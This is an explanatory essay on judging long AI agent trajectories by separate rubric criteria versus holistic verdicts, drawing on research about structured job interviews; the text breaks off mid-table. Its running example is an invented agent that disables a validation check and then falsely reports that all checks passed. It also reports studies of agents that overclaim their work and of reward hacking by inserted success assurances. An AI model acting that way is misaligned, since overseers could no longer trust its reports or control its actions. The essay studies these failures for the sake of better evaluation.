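# Evaluating long-running AI agents by separately scored criteria: accuracy and gaming

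## What it means to evaluate an agent by separate criteria

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a database, to reach a given goal. It works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again, until it stops and reports back. The trajectory is the full record of one run: every action, every result and the final report. A long-horizon task takes dozens to thousands of steps that depend on one another. After the run, a judge, who may be a person or another language model, decides whether the agent behaved well. The judge can read the trajectory and give one overall judgement, called a holistic verdict, or score several stated requirements one by one before reaching a verdict, much as interviewers in a structured job interview rate set qualities before they decide on a candidate.

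In an invented case, a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records to a new database. The instructions are to leave the validation checks on, keep the data on the company's own servers and write up the work at the end. At step 140 of 300, a check rejects 1,200 records with malformed phone numbers, and the agent switches the check off and loads the records as they are. At the last step, it reports that all records have moved and all checks have passed.

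### Why long trajectories are hard to judge

The act that matters in this example takes up one step of 300, and the steps around it look like ordinary competent work. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on this kind of difficulty. It uses recordings of people carrying out computer tasks, with a median of 121 steps per item, and swaps the instructions between closely related recordings so that a coherent piece of work is paired with a request it does not satisfy. In one pairing, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the 115-step recording adds a pentagon, then recolours and exports the logo as requested. A judge has to catch the wrong shape somewhere in the middle. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge model shown every screenshot has to find the little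 evidence that matters among a large amount that doesn't. A judge model shown only the last few screenshots may miss that evidence.

The judge also cannot simply compare the run with a model answer, because most long tasks have several good solutions. Two correct spreadsheets, for example, may list their rows in different orders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (Grace et al.) found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls was too rigid, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not thought of. It suggests that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. That advice is sensible for measuring ability, but following it in the database case would miss the fault, which lies in the path and not in the product.

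Judges can't trust the final report enough to use it as a shortcut. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of the work, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one case, also a database job, the agent said its fix would ensure that certain tables existed, but its own routine was discarding every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The developer found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

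Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The measure is lenient, since a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read.

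Even a judge who reads an agent's entire log may lack the fact that decides whether the agent succeeded. A booking agent can end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) defines a trajectory as the sequence (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, a_T, s_T), in which each a is an action, each s is the complete state of the environment after it, and T is the number of rounds. The agent observes only part of each state, so a judge who works from its log also sees only part.

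### Judge models

Human review of hundreds of steps is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly give the job to a judge model, a language model instructed to evaluate. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J receives the thing to evaluate, x, and a fixed context C, such as a list of criteria, and returns a verdict ŷ. This judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training. An agentic judge can also open a file, rerun a command or query the new database, and base its verdict on what it finds.

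Tools can give a judge evidence that the log lacks, but in tests by Lù and colleagues they made some models better judges and others worse. The choice between a fixed-context judge and an agentic one is also independent of the choice between a holistic verdict and separate criteria, because an agentic judge can inspect everything and still return a single overall impression.

### The procedure in four steps

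In its full form, evaluation by separate criteria means fixing the criteria before seeing the trajectory, gathering evidence for each criterion, scoring each one separately, and then reaching the verdict. A criterion is one stated requirement that a judge can score on its own. The list of criteria for a task, with any weights, is a rubric, and the score on one criterion is a sub-assessment. Rubrics differ in how detailed they are. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade each dimension of quality, from atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

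Fixing the criteria first prevents a judge who has already read the run from shaping them to fit it. Rosset and colleagues encountered this problem while building an evaluator for web agents. When a single model call both wrote and applied the rubric, it tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour, so they now generate the rubric from the task alone. In the database case, the run passes on "all records moved" but fails on "all records valid", so choosing the wording afterwards largely determines the result. No list written in advance covers every way a run can go wrong, so Rosset and colleagues add a later pass that looks for unrequested side effects, such as an agent buying a warranty when the user wanted only the product.

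Gathering evidence means finding the parts of the trajectory that bear on each criterion before deciding anything. In *EVIDENT* (2026), an evaluation of agents that operate graphical interfaces, the judge model starts by listing what is visible in the screenshots. It is instructed not to decide yet whether the agent succeeded, and the agent's own thoughts count as evidence only if the screen shows the same thing. Rosset and colleagues instead rate every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keep the few most relevant ones per criterion.

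In the strict sense, scoring separately means that the judge scores each criterion without seeing the other scores. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 long web tasks, makes one call to the judge model per criterion and supplies the whole trajectory each time. This gets expensive. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading its 24 investment-banking tasks cost $71.85 with four criteria per session and $9.87 with 64. Independent scoring also does not guarantee independent errors, because a model that reads the same misleading report for each criterion may well treat it as accurate every time.

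Aggregation is the rule that turns the sub-assessments into one verdict. It can be additive, as in *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of computer-use agents that scores each task as a weighted sum over the criteria. It can be all-or-nothing, so that one failed criterion fails the run. Or the judge can decide the verdict after seeing the scores. The choice of rule affects the result a good deal. On Jang and colleagues' tasks, the best agent earned an average criterion score of 68.9% but met every criterion on only 44.5% of the tasks.

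An evaluator can adopt any of these steps and leave out the rest, and most real systems do:

- *VitaBench* has hand-written criteria and an all-or-nothing verdict, but its judge model reads the trajectory in overlapping windows and keeps one running checklist for all the criteria.
- *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, tells the judge model to find evidence for each criterion, then collects all the scores in a single response.
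- In *APEX-Agents* (2026) the judge model grades each criterion independently without ever seeing the trajectory. It works from the agent's output and a log of the changes the agent made.
- Rosset and colleagues select evidence per criterion and then rescore the whole rubric together, with a separate verdict on whether the user got what they wanted.

All of these are "decomposed" evaluation in some sense, but a finding about one, such as that separate calls improve accuracy, may not apply to another that shares only the rubric.

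### The database run scored both ways

A holistic judge reads the 300 steps and the report, then gives a single verdict on whether the run was acceptable. A judge who notices step 140 and understands what it means for the final report will probably reject the run. One who skims past it will probably accept the run, because the other 299 steps are tidy and the summary is confident. A reader can't tell from the verdict alone whether the judge noticed the step.

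With five criteria, each scored 1 or 0, the same run looks like this.

| Criterion | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | A query finds all 200,000 records in the new database | 1 |
| Instructions kept | The agent switched off a validation check at step 140 | 0 |
| No harmful side effects | No changes to other tables or services | 1 |
| Honest report | The claim that all checks passed contradicts step 140 | 0 |
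| Data handled properly | No command copied records off the company's servers | 1 |

An all-or-nothing rule rejects the run. A sum with equal weights gives 0.6. If the company cares most about getting the job done and gives the first criterion a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.15, the total rises to 0.7, which might clear a pass mark. A judge who sees the five scores could reject the run for the false report alone. So the verdict also depends on how the scores are combined, even when every score is right.

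The score also depends on how the criteria are worded. The check is still off when the run ends, which one could call a harmful side effect. If it were counted that way, the agent would lose another point for the single act at step 140, and its equal-weight score would fall to 0.4. Rosset and colleagues ask for criteria that do not overlap so that an agent is not penalized more than once for the same error. The table above counts the switched-off check once, under instructions, and counts the false statement about it as a separate fault.

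### Measuring a judge's errors

Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with a trusted reference, usually careful human labels. The judge can make two kinds of error: a false pass, where it accepts a failed or unacceptable trajectory, and a false alarm, where it flags an acceptable trajectory as misconduct. When the only question is whether the task succeeded, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) call a rejected success a "false fail" in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They argue that the false-pass rate, the share of truly failed trajectories that the judge accepts, matters more than overall agreement, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use while a false fail only leads to a retry. That holds in their setting, but where a person must investigate every flag, false alarms also matter because they waste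 investigators' time.

Suppose a human reviewer and a judge model both assess 100 trajectories.

| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 of the 100 cases. The judge accepts 10 of the 30 that the human rejected, a false-pass rate of 33%, and rejects 10 of the 70 that the human accepted, a false-alarm rate of 14%. The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that accepted everything would agree with the human 70% of the time.

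Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would accept a trajectory with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would reject it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.58. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so the judge that accepts everything scores 0. For comparison, the two bankers who independently labelled the criteria for Dücker and colleagues agreed on 92.1% of them, a kappa of 0.82.

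Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, though. Two judges can have similar kappas and very different false-pass rates, so it helps to have both numbers.

### Fixed agents and agents that adapt

All these measures describe how a judge performs on existing trajectories. Separate criteria may make its verdicts on those trajectories more accurate, but that would not show that the verdicts stay accurate once the agent knows the criteria or its developer trains it on the scores. Dücker and colleagues state that they measured agreement with human labels and did not test whether a more accurate judge produces a better-trained agent.

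Reinforcement learning links the two. The model being trained, called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing actions, attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-reward behaviour more likely. If the reward is a judge's score, any behaviour that raises the score becomes more likely, even if nobody wanted it.

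If the ten false passes among the 100 trajectories all came with a confident final report, and the twenty failures that the judge caught did not, training on this judge's verdicts would reward confident reports. If every failed run eventually came with one, the false-pass rate could climb from 33% towards 100% even though the judge hadn't changed. Gaming means raising the measured score without improving what it is meant to measure, or while making it worse. Gaming that arises in training is called reward hacking. Yang and colleagues cite a real case in which a model trained to simulate the responses of software tools learned to insert assurances of success into them, which raised its scores from the judge without making the simulation more accurate.

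An agent can adapt without such training if its developer puts the rubric in the prompt or feeds the judge's comments back as advice, as *DRACO* does.

An agent can also game separate criteria without the judge making a mistake. Suppose the agent at step 140 cannot repair the phone numbers. If finishing the task has a weight of 0.4 and each other criterion has a weight of 0.15, an agent that stops and asks for help scores 0.60. One that switches off the check and conceals it scores 0.70, and one that switches off the check and admits it scores 0.85. The agent that followed its instructions scores lowest, even though every sub-assessment is correct.

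## What studies of human judges found about structured interviews and separate ratings

Psychologists have compared separate ratings with overall impressions since the 1950s, mostly in hiring. An interviewer and a judge of an agent's trajectory both have to turn a lot of mixed evidence into one decision, and both may form an opinion long before seeing all of it.

### Kahneman's army interview

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Daniel Kahneman, a 21-year-old lieutenant with a degree in psychology and mathematics, to redesign its interview for recruits. Under the old system, interviewers chatted with a recruit for fifteen minutes and then decided, according to RealClearBooks' *Interviewer for the War Machine* (2011). The system had failed badly at predicting how recruits would perform a few months later.

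Kahneman had just read a book by the psychologist Paul Meehl on statistical prediction, which left him wary of intuition. In an interview for Alliance for Decision Education's *Deciding, Fast and Slow*, he said he chose six attributes, wrote a set of questions for each, and had interviewers score each attribute before asking about the next. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* lists the six as sense of duty, sociability, energy level, punctuality, capacity for independent thought and what the army then called "masculine pride".

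The interviewers hated Kahneman's method of giving each recruit six separate ratings. They were bright and trained to form clinical impressions, and one told him that he was turning them into robots. As a compromise, he proposed that they complete the ratings his way, then close their eyes and judge how good a soldier the recruit would be.

When performance data became available some months later, the average of the six ratings predicted performance better than the old interview had. Unexpectedly, the closing judgement predicted it as well as the average did and added information that the average lacked. The two together predicted best, and the army built its final score from both.

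The gain was real but modest. *Intuition vs. Science* (2012) quotes Kahneman's summary that the army had gone from "completely useless" to "moderately useful", and adds that the six earlier scores seemed to influence the closing judgement heavily. The procedure was designed to have that effect. The result therefore supports an overall impression that an interviewer forms after scoring the parts, rather than the kind that the old interviewers formed over a chat.

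Kahneman attributes the difference to when interviewers form their overall impression. They tend to form it quickly and spend the remaining time justifying it, so the later questions add very little. In UBS's *Daniel Kahneman*, he says, "Intuition is okay, but you don't want to have it too early." He also warns that writing down partial scores is not enough, because a person who already knows the conclusion will produce scores that fit it. If a judge decides that the database migration went well and then fills in the five criteria, all five scores will reflect that one judgment.

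Psychologists use the term "halo effect" for the influence of a general impression on ratings of separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly distinct qualities, such as intelligence and physique, were more closely correlated than the qualities themselves plausibly could be. In an example from MIT Sloan Management Review, investors who have just watched an impressive product demonstration are tempted to rate the company's managers highly too.

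The army interview changed the questions, the scoring and the timing of the overall judgement all at once, so its success doesn't show which change mattered.

### The Mediating Assessments Protocol

The Mediating Assessments Protocol applies the army procedure to large decisions such as company acquisitions. MIT Sloan Management Review presents it as a remedy for three faults in the way people form impressions: impressions are more coherent than the facts, they form early and change slowly, and they give some facts far too much weight. For an acquisition it works like this:

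1. The decision-makers name a handful of attributes that matter to the decision, such as the expected gain in revenue or the quality of the target's managers.
2. A team investigates each attribute and writes a chapter on it that ends with a rating. The rating answers how strongly the evidence in that chapter supports or opposes the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is.
3. The board goes through the chapters in order. Members consider each rating individually and then as a group, and accept or change it. Nobody comments on the deal as a whole.
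4. The board sees all the ratings side by side, discusses the deal and votes.

The instruction in step 2 to leave importance aside is easy to overlook. Without it, a rater who thinks a topic is trivial may give it a mild score even when the evidence is very bad, and the board will then discount the topic again for the same reason.

The protocol makes an exception for deal-breakers. Evidence of accounting fraud ends the process at once, and evaluators start with the attributes that could rule out an option by themselves. The protocol also avoids fixed weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because a formula does not allow for interactions among the criteria. Instead, decision-makers make a final judgement after seeing the scores.

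There is little direct evidence for the protocol, so the case for it rests on the research on interviews. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported that meetings took less time and some decisions were distinctly better, but according to the article, measuring the effect will take years.

### How well interviews predict performance

In that research, the validity of an interview is the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance, usually as their supervisors rate it. A validity of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

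Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, report estimates they first published in 2022. Structured interviews had a mean validity of 0.42, the highest of any common selection method, and unstructured interviews had 0.19. A standard summary from 1998 had reported higher values, 0.51 and 0.38 respectively. If scores and performance both follow a normal curve, a validity of 0.42 means that about 64% of the candidates in the top half on the interview will also be in the top half on performance. With a validity of 0.19 the share is about 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

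Validity varies widely around these means. In the middle 80% of settings, the validity of structured interviews runs from 0.18 to 0.66. For unstructured interviews, the same range starts just below zero and, if it is symmetrical, reaches about 0.39. A carelessly built structured interview can therefore predict worse than a good unstructured one. The result for structured interviews also rests on less evidence than its prominence suggests. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, notes that it comes from 105 studies with 7,864 people, compared with 884 studies with 88,894 people for tests of mental ability.

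Another problem is that these studies measure job performance by supervisors' ratings, which are human judgements with halo effects of their own. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* points out that performance itself accounts for only a small part of the variation in such ratings. The studies therefore mostly test how well one person's judgement predicts another's.

### The dispute over range restriction

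Researchers usually have performance data only for people who got the job. If an employer hires only high scorers, the employees' scores lie close together, and the correlation with performance comes out lower than it would among all applicants. This is range restriction. A standard correction is

r_c = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation among employees and U is the spread (standard deviation) of applicants' scores divided by the spread of employees' scores.

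The correction for the narrower spread of employees' scores can be large. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) assembled 245 validity coefficients from 86,311 people. In the studies of job performance, structured interviews had an average observed correlation of 0.27. Correcting for noise in supervisors' ratings, which lowers any correlation with them, raises the figure to 0.34. If employees' scores have 68% of the spread of applicants' scores, U is 1.47, and the formula gives 0.47. More than a quarter of that 0.47 comes from an estimate of how varied the rejected applicants were.

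Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013) reanalysed the same data in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* and found that the advantage of structured interviews disappeared. They argued that employers almost never hire on the interview score alone. Employers hire on a mix of considerations related to what the interview measures, which narrows the range of candidates' true standing but not the random error in their scores. The correction for this indirect restriction depends on how noisy the interview is. Unstructured interviews are noisier, so the same 68% implies that hiring narrowed the true range more severely, and the correction raises their estimated validity more.

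| Estimate of validity for job performance | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Corrected for noisy ratings and direct restriction | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Corrected for noisy ratings and indirect restriction | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same, adjusted for publication bias | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Sackett and colleagues, from other meta-analyses | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Adjusting for publication bias reverses the order of structured and unstructured interviews. The adjustment assumes that the results of a complete set of studies would scatter symmetrically around the average, and it fills in results that seem to be missing. It added 19 low results to the 106 for structured interviews and none to the 39 for unstructured ones. Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt treat this as a sensitivity test, since nobody can check whether the 19 studies exist.

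Sackett and colleagues objected to the size of the range corrections used across the field. About 80% of the studies in the meta-analyses they reviewed were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people already in the job. The correction factors, however, generally came from predictive studies, in which applicants took the test before the employer hired. In a concurrent study, the employer hired people by some other method, so the range of interview scores narrows only to the extent that those scores correlate with that method. Applying the larger factor from predictive studies to every study therefore inflates the result. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they saw no sound basis for estimating the restriction.

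The critics replied that restriction is not zero just because information about it is missing. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, called the recommendation sweeping and pointed out that concurrent studies never have data on applicants, so requiring such data would mean never correcting them. They proposed estimating the spread of applicants' scores from national norms, adjusted downward. They also cited older meta-analyses in which concurrent and predictive studies produced similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction.

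In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues favoured correcting for range restriction whenever the necessary information exists. They argued that the interview would have to correlate at about 0.70 with the original hiring method before restriction mattered much, and that correlations between different methods are generally 0.50 or lower. They also noted that their critics had quoted only half of a sentence about the older evidence, and that the other half reports lower validity where the employer had used the test to select people. For tests of mental ability, the correlations were 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies that did not use the test for hiring, and 0.26 in those that did.

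Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) call the 2022 ranking "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*. Sackett and colleagues have the better case on concurrent studies, since a large correction for range restriction needs some evidence that the restriction was large. But only the observed correlations require no assumption about absent applicants, and these are 0.27 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structured interviews probably predict better on average, but the data do not establish that they predict twice as well.

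In the 2013 reanalysis, Oh and colleagues also report earlier work showing that the average of three or four unstructured interviews is about as valid as one structured interview. This finding matters more for judge models than the ranking does. If it is right, much of the benefit of structure comes from reducing noise, and an evaluator can also reduce noise by asking more people for their overall impression.

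### What "structure" bundles together

Researchers have identified 15 separate elements of interview structure, and as Kulikowski complains, no single standard structured interview exists. A manager who reads that structured interviews work does not learn whether it is enough to put arbitrary questions in a fixed order. Five ingredients bear on the evaluation of agents:

- **Job analysis.** Someone studies the job and decides which abilities it needs.
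- **Standard questions.** Every candidate answers the same ones.
- **Anchored scales.** Each score has a description or a known example attached. The venture capital firm, for instance, compared each founder with named founders it had met before.
- **Separate ratings.** The interviewer scores each attribute by itself.
- **A combining rule.** A formula fixed in advance turns the ratings into a decision.

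The validity figures reflect the combined effect of all these features, and some of that effect probably comes from the first, the job analysis. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that structured interviews predict well partly because good ones measure the abilities the job demands. Interviews are much more likely to do this after a job analysis. McDaniel and colleagues had earlier found that validity depends on what an interview asks about as well as how it is conducted. An employer could get the benefit of a job analysis and still give each candidate one overall rating.

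### Separate ratings of the same material

Experiments that change only the form of the rating are more relevant to evaluating agents. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) reports two, run after the US National Institutes of Health declined to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals on the ground that nobody had tested them on scientific material. People at scientific conventions rated talks with either one overall score or a separate score for each of five criteria. Raters who used the five criteria agreed with one another more in four of six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of those four and across all six combined. For posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

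In the experiment, scoring separate criteria made the ratings more repeatable in most sessions. This doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, because nobody could mark the talks as right or wrong. The sum of five scores is usually steadier than a single score because random errors partly cancel, and raters can agree because they share a bias.

Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, asked people to rate colleges and job applicants, either as a whole or by scoring each of four characteristics independently. In the two experiments on colleges, the combined separate ratings followed the stated characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. This result is almost guaranteed when the rater scores exactly those characteristics and someone else adds up the scores. A harder test compared both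 kinds of rating with the choices the same people made between pairs of options. The separate ratings matched those choices better when people rated 10 colleges, but not when they rated 60.

Participants preferred overall ratings in all three experiments. The third, with job applicants, explored whether this was because overall ratings let people count considerations they find appealing but know to be illegitimate. The separate procedure generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics, which fits that explanation. This also suggests a benefit of separate scores that has little to do with average accuracy, since a judge who has to score "honest report" is less able to disguise a liking for the agent's confident prose.

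Education researchers are more divided. In a 2009 presentation on grading, Sadler argued that grading by several criteria fixed in advance rests on weak theory and often produces unsound judgements. He preferred to reach an overall judgement first and then explain the reasons for it, the order Kahneman warned against. Sadler's approach has an advantage when a piece of work fails in a way that nobody listed, but it is weaker when there is reason to doubt the judge's first impression. *How Reliable is Performance-Based Assessment* (Sievers, 2023) reports that educational research has reached no consensus on which method is more reliable, let alone more accurate.

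### Combining the ratings

The evidence is firmer on a separate question, whether to combine scores by formula or by judgement. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes mechanical combination, which follows a rule, from holistic combination, which happens in the decision-maker's head. The scores that go into a mechanical rule can still be subjective, as interview ratings are. The Apgar score works this way: a doctor or midwife gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs and adds them up. The tutorial reports that across several meta-analyses, mechanical combination predicts as well as holistic combination or better.

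The main reason is consistency. People who combine information in their heads give the same fact more weight in one case than in the next, and let weak evidence dilute strong evidence. A rule applies the same weights every time, and the exact weights often matter little. Equal weights tend to do almost as well as weights chosen by experts, and often almost as well as weights estimated from data.

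Meijer and colleagues illustrate the options with five invented candidates, each with four scores out of 5. Candidate 5 has the highest total, 17, but does not impress the decision-maker, who gives an overall impression score of 2.5. Candidate 3 has the lowest total, 11, but makes a good impression, scored at 3.5. A decision-maker who followed the impression would prefer candidate 3. If the impression is added as a fifth score with equal weight, candidate 5 still wins, by 19.5 to 14.5. If the impression counted for half of the result, candidate 5 would tie for first place with two weaker candidates.

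The army's formula is of this kind, because it counts the interviewer's closing judgement as one more number and doesn't let the interviewer use it to overrule the rest. Meijer and colleagues report that adding such a judgement generally neither helps nor harms, as long as its weight stays modest, but Kahneman found that it helped. Perhaps his interviewers noticed things about recruits that the six sets of questions missed. If so, the value of a final impression depends on how complete the criteria are.

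Letting the decision-maker change the formula's result afterwards tends to reduce accuracy. Meijer and colleagues therefore disagree with the Mediating Assessments Protocol, which ends in a free discussion and a vote. The protocol gives up some consistency so that decision-makers can respond to combinations of facts that no formula anticipated, and so that executives will be willing to use it. Final judgement can add more in rare decisions with unusual facts than in routine decisions with many similar cases, where the formula is the better choice.

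For simple rules to work, however, each score should relate positively to the outcome and to the other scores. An equal-weight sum may also predict worse than one strong criterion alone when the other criteria are weak predictors but closely related to it and to each other. A rubric with one decisive item and ten minor ones about presentation could have this problem.

### Candidates who try to raise their score

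Asking everyone the same questions makes an interview easier to prepare for. A candidate who learns that interviewers score "sense of duty" can rehearse a story about it, true or not. But a structured interview also leaves less room for charm and small talk, so separate scoring could make an interview either easier or harder to game.

The validity figures don't show which effect is larger. Sackett and colleagues note that applicants may differ from current employees in several ways, including their incentive to fake. Employees have little to gain from inventing a story for a researcher, and they are the subjects in about 80% of the studies across the selection methods reviewed. If interview studies follow that pattern, the validity of 0.42 comes mainly from people with little reason to game the interview. Even a direct comparison of applicants and employees would be hard to interpret, because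 lower validity among applicants could come from faking or from range restriction, since the employer has used the scores to hire.

Coaching raises a similar difficulty. Sackett and colleagues note that several of the best predictors, such as job knowledge tests, measure things people can improve by studying, and they see an advantage in employers being able to tell candidates how to improve. That kind of coaching raises both the score and later job performance, but a coach can also raise the score alone by teaching a candidate which phrases earn a high mark on "teamwork". The interviewer hears the same good answer in both cases, and the difference shows only in the candidate's work after hiring.

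Candidates can practise impression management, the effort to come across well, without lying. Kulikowski suggests that skill in handling emotions helps candidates impress recruiters, and that selection without ability tests may favour self-confidence over ability. He thinks structure reduces such biases but does not remove them. He argues for ability tests and does not measure the effect. The confident final reports of coding agents pose much the same problem for a judge.

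Human candidates also have little chance to learn how to game an interview, because they attend only a few and seldom see their scores. A policy in training receives a score after every attempt, so it might learn to game an interview format that has held up against ordinary applicants for decades.

### From interviews to trajectories

Structured interviews are valuable partly because they make different candidates supply comparable evidence about the same abilities. A judge of a finished trajectory asks no questions, and two judges who read the same 300-step log already have the same evidence. Any part of the gap between 0.42 and 0.19 that comes from better questions therefore doesn't carry over to judging trajectories. An agentic judge recovers a little of that benefit because it can run the same query on the new database after every attempt.

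The experiments with talks and colleges are a closer match to agent evaluation, since their raters also judged fixed material. But they are the weakest evidence on accuracy, because they measured agreement and consistency without an independent record of the truth. Evaluators of agents can create such a record by carefully labeling facts, such as whether the agent switched off the check at step 140.

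Job analysis clearly corresponds to deciding what the rubric should contain. Anchored scales also carry over, either as descriptions of each score or as yes-or-no criteria with examples. Scoring before forming an overall view carries over in principle, but studies of people can't establish whether a judge model has a first impression to postpone, so answering that requires experiments on the models.

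Combining separate ratings needs more care with agents than in hiring. An interviewer predicts average performance over months or years, and a recruit's punctuality may well make up for being a little unsociable. But an agent's trajectory can contain a single act that nothing else makes up for. If the scores are summed, good data handling can offset the database agent's false report. The Mediating Assessments Protocol's exception for deal-breakers fits this case better than the averages that work well in hiring.

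Adaptation also threatens the conditions that make simple sums work. Good qualities tend to go together among job candidates, but in the database case, "task done" and "instructions kept" conflict. The research on equal weights does not support adding scores that conflict.

The result about averaging interviews also applies to tests of judge models. A judge that makes five calls, one per criterion, should have to beat the average of five overall verdicts on the same trajectory. If it only beats a single overall verdict, the improvement may come from reading the trajectory five times rather than from scoring the criteria separately.

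## What theory predicts about accuracy and about gaming

Averaging several scores for the same trajectory reduces random error, whether they are criterion scores or repeated overall verdicts. How much it reduces the error depends on how correlated the scores' errors are.

### How errors average out

Suppose a judge gives one trajectory k scores and takes their mean as the verdict. Each score is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero over many trajectories, and each has variance s² (the average of its square). Any two errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always equal.

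The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances. Here there are k variances of s² and k(k − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum by k to get the mean divides its variance by k², so

variance of the mean error = [ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

If each score has error variance s², averaging six scores with unrelated errors reduces the variance to about 0.17s². If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.5, the variance drops only to about 0.58s². Adding scores reduces only the part of the variance that comes from errors the scores don't share, so even a thousand scores with r = 0.5 would leave about 0.50s².

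The same result can be expressed as an equivalent number of independent scores. If each pair of scores has correlation r, k scores are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.5, six scores are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more scores can never raise that number above 1/r = 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the formula to panels of judge models and finds that nine judges amount to two effective votes.

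The formula also holds when the scores measure different things, as scores on separate criteria do. The verdict then estimates the average of several true values, but its error is still the average of the separate errors.

Averaging scores reduces the slips specific to each criterion, but not the error from a halo, which is a mistaken general impression that enters every score. If each error is the sum of these two parts, the correlation r is the share of the error variance that comes from the impression. In the database case, a judge who trusts the agent's confident report will probably be too generous on "task done", "instructions kept" and "honest report", and averaging the three scores will not correct this. If half of the variance comes from the impression, six scores make the verdict 1.7 times as precise as one score, whereas independent errors would have made it six times as precise.

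The correlation between scores does not measure r, because good agents tend to do well on several criteria, so even a perfect judge's scores would correlate. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a critical review of research on human raters, argues that nobody has cleanly separated this "true halo" from illusory halo, and recommends a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) similarly argues that when judge models grade essays, the raw correlations between criteria mostly reflect real differences in ability. An evaluator therefore needs trusted labels for each criterion to estimate r.

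The same formula applies to averaging five overall verdicts, so how they compare with five criterion scores depends on s² and r. If repeated overall verdicts have r = 0.8, the average of five has an error variance of 0.84s². For five criterion scores with r = 0.5, it is 0.60s². Some such difference is plausible, because a model tends to repeat its mistake when it answers the same question twice, but can use different evidence to answer different questions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. Narrow questions may also be easier, which would lower s². But most of the advantage disappears if the judge answers all five questions from the agent's final report.

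### What the combining rule does to errors

Errors in individual scores can cancel when the scores are averaged, but under an all-or-nothing rule a single wrong score is enough to fail a good run. If a judge marks each of ten criteria correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, a flawless run passes with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, because all ten marks must be right. To pass 95% of flawless runs, the judge would need to be right 99.5% of the time on each criterion.

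Relaxing the rule makes flawless runs more likely to pass, but it also makes flawed runs much more likely to pass. The table gives the probability that the same judge passes a run under each of two rules.

| Rule | Flawless run | Run that fails one criterion |
|---|---|---|
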